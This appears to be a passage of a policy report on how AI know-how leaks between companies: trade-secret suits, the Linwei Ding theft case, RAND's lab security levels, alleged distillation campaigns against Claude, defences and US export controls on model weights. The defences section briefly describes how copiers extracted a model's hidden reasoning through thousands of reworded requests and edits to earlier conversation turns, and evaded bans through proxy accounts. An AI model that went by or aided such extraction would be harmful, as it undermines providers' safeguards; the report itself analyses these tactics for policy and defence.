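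To a competitor, a head start in methods is worth roughly the computing power it saves. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, methods *n* months ahead are equivalent to multiplying one's chips by 2^(*n*/8), which is 1.24 for 2.5 months and 2.4 for ten months. This average understates a rare jump such as o1, but it suggests why copying methods alone rarely lets a follower catch up.

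Epoch reaches a similar conclusion by comparing spending on computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a gap that large. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai also still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so borrowed know-how has evidently not removed their need to experiment.

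### What trade-secret law can stop

Trade-secret law permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, so OpenAI had no claim under it against a company that worked out o1's method from the announcement and its own experiments. OpenAI could sue over theft or a breach of confidence if it could prove one.

California, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, also gives employers little power to stop researchers from joining competitors. Its courts refuse to enforce almost all non-compete clauses. In some other states, an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects that argument because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains.

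Elon Musk's company xAI has tested how much a plaintiff must show in a trade-secret case. xAI says that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that two of them took confidential material. It alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI obtained a temporary court order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its material had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI too.

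Judge Rita Lin dismissed an earlier version of that suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI, not what OpenAI did. The next version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 model. According to xAI, his slides covered its training recipes and which had produced the best results, and the first slide was labeled "confidential".

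Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June 2026. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself encourage them to reveal secrets. She found that the interviewers could have thought the label referred to the recruitment talks, which Li had agreed to keep confidential. A company is liable under the federal statute only if it acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret, and courts take "acquire" to mean active conduct, so hearing a secret would not have been enough even if the interviewers had recognised it. Other courts need not follow the decision, but on Lin's reading a company can ask a competitor's engineers for a technical talk about their work with little legal risk, as long as it does not ask for secrets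 or knowingly use them.

xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI, since an engineer who never started work there could hardly have put anything to use. As protection for the secrets, though, the order may have been worth more than a later award of damages.

If the suit had gone ahead, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used xAI's secrets. This is unusually difficult with AI because even a model's developers often cannot trace one of its abilities to a particular piece of code. Beck Reed Riden points to a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The same argument is weaker in AI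 because followers regularly catch up within months by lawful means.

Apple has made more progress against OpenAI in a dispute over consumer devices. Its allegations include the use of a stolen laptop. Apple sued in July 2026, and in October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has filed its own claims.

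### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can pursue an individual thief without proving what a new employer did, but they are slow. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that from May 2022 he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, more than 1,000 of them by the prosecutors' count. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training models.

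Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In a document he circulated that November, the company said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding did not tell Google about either company. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left.

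Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, which those charges required, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison, because he considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

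Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its seed money. MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

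The jury reached its verdict 44 months after the first upload, several times longer than followers now take to match a frontier model. The threat of prison may deter other employees, but a trial that late cannot undo what a competitor has already learned. Ding's files might have stayed valuable longer than a training trick would, because a large computing system is complicated and outsiders see little of it. But a company could use them only if it also had thousands of chips and engineers who could build such a system.

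### RAND's five levels of security

If the courts offer so little protection, a company has to stop its know-how from leaving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what that would take after consulting 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. They define five cumulative levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. At every level, they assume that the company already protects its model weights to a suitable standard.

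| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step login, encrypted disks, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive research only for teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
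| 4 | A normal state operation: 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation: 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, living quarters on site, separate staff for each top compartment | Security takes priority over getting work done |

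Compartments, which limit each person to part of the know-how, are the main defence from level 2 upwards. They are informal at first, but at level 4 encryption separates them, so a spy on the staff could reach only one area. They also hinder research the most, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Levels 4 and 5 can take years to prepare, and some of their measures may need a government's help.

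Ding was an insider, the kind of attacker that level 3 addresses. Level 3 measures include software that detects and blocks transfers of sensitive files, which could plausibly have caught his year of uploads. That software would not stop an engineer from describing a training recipe in a job interview. The experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees, who retain what they know at any level of security.

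The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. For the higher levels, most accepted that defending against states required strong and expensive measures, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded and soundproofed rooms, but most from intelligence agencies considered them essential. RAND does not estimate how much each level would slow research, and it leaves companies to decide which level of protection each secret should get.

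### Whether to lock down the laboratories

A stolen training method can improve every model its new owner later trains, while a stolen model is useful only until a better one replaces it. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful enough for general use. A competitor that had obtained it before publication could have applied it to each later generation of its models. Better methods also let a country short of chips do more with the ones it has. A company can protect a model's weights by guarding a few servers, but it cannot protect its methods that way.

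The history of o1 supports a more limited policy. OpenAI kept the method secret for ten months before the launch, but afterwards competitors could learn from the product and the announcement. Level 5 security inside OpenAI would not have prevented this. To keep the method secret for much longer, OpenAI would have had to withhold the model from the market and give up the revenue.

A lockdown would also slow the leader's own research, and that loss grows with time. If it delays every leak by *d* months and slows the leader by a fraction *s*, the leader gains *d* months once but loses *s* months of progress every month afterwards. Against a competitor that does its own research at full speed, the lockdown leaves the leader better off for only *d*/*s* months. In an invented example, a 10 per cent slowdown would cancel a three-month gain after 30 months, and a 25 per cent slowdown would cancel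 it after a year.

A competitor that only copies, by contrast, slows down when the leader does because it has less to copy, so it stays the extra three months behind. A lockdown therefore suits a government that fears imitation by a foreign state better than it suits a company competing with other American laboratories. Real followers both copy and do their own research. DeepSeek learned from o1's release, but it trained R1 with an algorithm it had developed itself. Leaders also learn from followers, and a laboratory whose researchers could not travel or talk freely would probably learn less.

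Many secrets also lose most of their value before the benefits of a lockdown could outweigh its drawbacks. Buck names three once-unpublished findings about algorithms that he thinks mattered for AI safety, including the Chinchilla laws and o1's training method, and all three are now fairly public. RAND expects some innovations to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The longer-lasting ones are probably those that customers cannot observe and that require a lot of detailed knowledge to reproduce, such as preparing data or running very large clusters of chips. Strictly limiting access to a few such projects would slow a company much less than applying level 4 security everywhere.

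Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition pushes companies to release models sooner. It could then grow sharply if one company gets far ahead of the others and doesn't release its best models. Competitors would have no product to learn from, so controlling staff and documents would protect far more than it could have in 2024.

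## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns against Claude

Any company that sells access to a model gives competitors the chance to distil it, by training their own models on its answers. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models, and three US security agencies made much the same accusation.

### How distillation works

A developer starts by choosing tasks that its own model, the "student", should get better at. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. Then it discards the bad ones, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works. Finally it trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself. For an answer of *T* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, training reduces

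loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token number *t*, having seen the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. At 90 per cent it is 0.11, and the student by then writes much as the teacher would.

Distillation also works on problems that the student model always fails, where the reinforcement learning used to train o1 and R1 would teach it nothing. The teacher model's written solution corrects the student at every token, so copiers want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning more than its final answers.

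A small number of good answers can be useful for training another model. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months earlier.

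The teacher model can also write practice problems and grade attempts for the student model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

Guarding the weights or requiring an export licence for them does not prevent distillation, because the teacher's weights never leave the owner's servers. The student is trained on the teacher's answers, which the owner sells to customers. The student's weights are its own and differ from the teacher's, so investigators have no stolen file to look for.

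Trade-secret law is also poorly suited to the problem, since answers that a company gives to any paying customer are hardly secret. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify for protection, and a court might treat using a false identity as an improper means of getting it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that trade-secret law and the federal computer-fraud statute are adequate against a large campaign with state ties. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, but a contract is hard to enforce against a customer who signed up under a false name.

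### The allegations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says Chinese laboratories reach Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards and then resell access. Some laboratories also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around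 OpenAI's access restrictions.

In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic said Alibaba's campaign had involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of using Fable to build Kimi K3.

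The NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September with a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

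Parts of the advisory should be read with caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated R1, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, though OpenAI lets anyone download it.

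Anthropic published its largest figures two days later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven companies and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table assume that the campaigns dated "May to July" lasted all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
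| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, which news reports round to nearly 200 million. The total overlaps with the June figure for Alibaba, so adding the two would count the overlap twice.

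Some of these exchanges also served other purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, passed off the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. If both claims are true, the two companies sent an American competitor their customers' secrets, including passwords for a Russian government database. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

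Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls. It says it identified them with high confidence from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. The agencies' advisory lends support to Anthropic's claims, although the two accounts differ on Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable, while Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models and names Fable as a target only in Z.ai's case. When Kimi K3 came out, Fable had been on sale for about six weeks at most, with an interruption in June, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

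Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, according to Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques* (2026), a French version of a Reuters report. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

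Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic calls it legitimate, saying frontier laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Critics add that American companies built those models from other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Johnson calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught. The criticism weakens the companies' moral claim to their models' answers, but it does not excuse using stolen payment cards or secretly forwarding customers' data.

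### How much copying helps

Epoch AI examined the value of distillation in April 2026. One piece of evidence came from DeepSeek, which had trained several smaller Qwen models with R1 as the teacher. The table shows how many parameters (learned numbers) each model uses per token and its scores on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
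|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 per cent of R1's score on the science test. The smallest student did little better on the science test than the 25 per cent it would have got by guessing.

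The savings in computing power were just as uneven. Epoch estimated that distillation reduced the initial training needed by a factor of a hundred or more for a given MATH score, but only severalfold for a given science score. Anyone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what copying can do.

Epoch had to rely on rougher comparisons for broader ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power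 and distillation makes that power three times as effective, the follower still has the equivalent of three tenths of the leader's.

Epoch also doubts that copying alone can produce a model that reasons well on many kinds of tasks. That usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the follower needs its own chips, practice problems and software. But copying can reduce the work at this stage too. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning, which saves engineers' time even if the student model never imitates Claude's answers.

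Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. OpenAI's small models, for example, often do worse than its large ones on tasks that depend on recalling many facts. This could partly explain why open models trail further on private tests than on public ones. A distilled model mostly learns what the model it copies can already do, so distillation helps a follower catch up but does little to help it overtake. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

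### Does the volume explain the followers' success?

A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Counts of exchanges are inconclusive, partly because a copier soon has enough data. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude by February. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced that much, each averaged about 7,700 tokens, and collecting 4 billion would take some 520,000 exchanges. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have done that in little more than four hours. Copying a broader set of skills would take more data, but probably not hundreds of times more.

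The companies that copied most from Claude did not build the best open models. In February, MiniMax's count was almost 90 times DeepSeek's. By September, Alibaba's was 44 times Z.ai's, though over a longer period. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai built most of the year's strongest open models. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, so a ranking of open models may understate its success.

DeepSeek is the most puzzling case. It released V4 in April, two months after Anthropic reported only 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. If those exchanges were as long on average as MiniMax's, they total about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what distilling R1 takes. DeepSeek may have copied more from other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing. If it did neither, Claude's answers contributed little to V4.

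The lag did not shrink in proportion to the copying. Anthropic's total rose about twelvefold between February and September, while most estimates of the lag stayed between three and eight months. Some of the rise may reflect better detection. Copying might also have kept the lag from growing while American companies pulled further ahead in computing power.

Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still hoped to release it by the end of the year, until new US limits on rented chips threatened a longer delay. By this account, the safeguards set Z.ai back by a month or two at most. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches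 much larger ones.

A source told Reuters that Moonshot also slowed down, and that it began collecting data from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. These are anonymous accounts of two companies that both have reason to blame American restrictions for delays. Still, they suggest that a follower slows down when models become harder to copy, and that it can make up part of the loss by copying other models.

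### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to hide the reasoning. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting the model to reveal its reasoning. One laboratory had tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests for Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked for a larger campaign.

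Hiding a model's reasoning makes each stolen answer less valuable, but the copier still gets the answer itself, including any working code. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from launch, and DeepSeek still published a comparable model within about four months. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached a conclusion, and the new safeguard may stop developers from editing long conversations for legitimate reasons.

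Identity checks and bans are meant to keep copiers out altogether. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, and demands proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Uren describes a grey market whose agents, if forged documents fail, travel to poor countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person.

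Much of the proxy market's revenue comes from students, professors and programmers who want Claude for ordinary work and can get it for 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they also sell the conversations to model makers. As long as ordinary users in China want Claude and cannot buy it openly, proxies will have customers whose conversations can supply model makers with data.

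Blocking most of the traffic may therefore achieve little. If Anthropic had stopped 99 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges, 1.5 million would have got through, about three times the number estimated above for distilling R1. The remaining exchanges would cost more, but the starting price is low. At an assumed official price of $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. A stricter filter would also turn away more honest customers, who, unlike the copiers, have no team working to get around it.

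Companies can detect more copying by sharing information, since one proxy network may use several companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing so by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sharing warnings is easy, but it protects everyone only if all the companies act on them. For example, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

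The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the data is less useful for training. This could be more effective than a ban, because a banned customer knows at once to open another account. But the agencies say some companies already check the quality of answers for signs of this. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would also pay for worse answers without knowing it.

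### Sanctions and the state of US policy

By mid-November 2026 the US government had warned Chinese companies about distillation many times but had not sanctioned any of them for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

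The day after the committee's vote, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with companies, help develop good defensive practice and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable, wording that Uren mocks for committing the government to nothing.

The government's main threat is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the department will probably refuse it. An interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), published by The Straits Times in June, reported that the administration had held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings over distillation.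 *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no listing over distillation had followed by mid-October.

Later that month, two members of Congress proposed a bill to set voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, as described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The government has gone further on chips, with the November rule on rented computing power, which also limits how much training can be done with copied data.

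Putting a company on a sanctions list would not directly stop it from copying Claude, since it already gets Claude's answers under false names. The threat of sanctions is greatest for a company with a lot to lose in the United States, such as Alibaba, which has operations there and shares on the New York Stock Exchange. A small laboratory that depends on Chinese investors and customers has less to fear. Sanctions also put other trade with China at risk, including American access to its rare earth minerals, so the harm would fall largely on industries other than AI.

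### Keeping the model off the market

Restricting who can use a model is the only defence with a nearly clean record so far. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Uren argues that the June licence order probably would have prevented distillation too, but only because it kept almost everyone from using the models.

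Whether withholding a model is worthwhile depends on who wants the lead. Suppose followers would match a new model through their own research *N* months after its training ends, or by copying it *c* months after its release, whichever comes first. If the company delays the release by *d* months, then

lead in possession = the smaller of *N* and *d* + *c*,

months of selling alone = the smaller of *N* − *d* and *c*.

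Suppose, with invented values, that *N* is six months and *c* is four. If the company releases the model immediately, it has the capability to itself for four months and can sell it throughout. If it delays release by three months, it has the capability to itself for six months but can sell it for only the last three. The delay gives a government that wants to keep the capability from a rival two more months, but the company loses revenue that would have paid for its next model. The company might still accept the delay if using the model privately speeds up its own research enough. However, American competitors may release an equally good model while it waits.

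## The US export control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

A company that keeps its best model off the market may still want to place a copy of the weights in a data centre abroad, for example to serve foreign customers quickly. In January 2025 the US government began to require export licences for such copies if the model was powerful enough. This was the first US export control on AI models themselves, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025).

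BIS issued the control a week before President Biden left office, as part of a larger rule on chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that US agencies expected advanced models to support cyberattacks, help with mass surveillance and make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and that BIS thought this kind of evasion was an even greater risk with weights because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly.

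### What the rule covered

The rule gave model weights their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. The entry covered closed models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations, meaning the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. BIS considered this number a reasonable proxy for a model's ability. For language models, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens.

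Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, a little over a third of the threshold. According to Mondaq, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total.

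Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, but BIS broadly exempted transfers to companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. The exemption covered their sites in third countries too, as long as the receiving site met certain security standards and was not in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For almost everyone else, BIS would refuse a licence by default. An American company could therefore have put its model in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but it would probably not have got permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

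BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered models that foreigners trained abroad, by treating a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre used chips subject to American export controls, the weights were subject to them too. Simpson Thacher points out that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give its own model to another Chinese company inside China. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, since foreign developers might not know of the rule or might ignore it.

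The rule exempted three kinds of model:

- models whose weights the developer had published;
- closed models that took fewer training operations than the largest published model;
- closed models built on a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

### How the rule weakened itself

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It exempted weaker closed models because nobody would go to the trouble of smuggling one when a better model was free. Both reasons made sense, but together they tied the control to decisions by developers all over the world. A closed model needed a licence only if its training operations reached

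the larger of 10^26 and the operations behind the largest published model.

At first the second figure was below 10^26 and had no effect. But if any company, American or Chinese, had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that level would have become free to export, and each larger open release would have raised the level further. BIS may have expected this to happen slowly. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Most later estimates have been near or below the bottom of that range.

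The number of training operations is also a poor measure of how good a model is. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's, but it beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. An open model this efficient would not have raised the exemption level, however good it was, so a company could have needed a licence to export a closed model worse than one anybody could download.

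Better methods undermined the threshold in another way. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes, after *t* years,

10^26 / *g*^*t*.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations after two years. The threefold rate is an assumption, but it is close to the estimate RAND cited, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, is the source of that estimate and gives a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

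| Assumed improvement per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

At the threefold rate, a developer with as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B could match a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations about 11 months later. At the slowest rate in the table it would take 20 months, and at the fastest 7. The new model would be far below the threshold, so its owner could send it anywhere without a licence. The rule counted only training operations, and these rates also leave out some of the gains that reasoning models make by computing for longer at each use.

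To keep controlling the same capability, BIS would have had to cut the threshold by about two thirds every year. Lawyers at both Simpson Thacher and Gibson Dunn expected it to raise the threshold instead. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to preserve America's lead by protecting only the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears, so preventing that use would require lowering the threshold. BIS had given both aims as reasons for the rule, and no single threshold could serve both for long.

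### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Chip makers and allied governments had objected to the rule, mainly because of its limits on chips.

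The rule nevertheless remained law. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a regulation to rescind parts of it, but withdrew the regulation in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit office, then concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the May 2025 press release was itself a rule, because it suspended everyone's obligations, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The decision did not bring the control back into use.

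BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented computing power. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS acknowledged that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The removal ended the US claim to control weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For a year and a half, companies had been unsure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

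The control remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it, so there is no evidence from practice of how well it would have worked. Enforcement would probably have changed little for the leading American companies. They sell access to their closed models and share the weights only with a few cloud partners, most of which would have qualified for the exception. It would have mattered more to companies that license closed weights to foreign customers, and to governments outside the allied group that wanted a frontier model on their own servers.

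### The encryption controls of the 1990s

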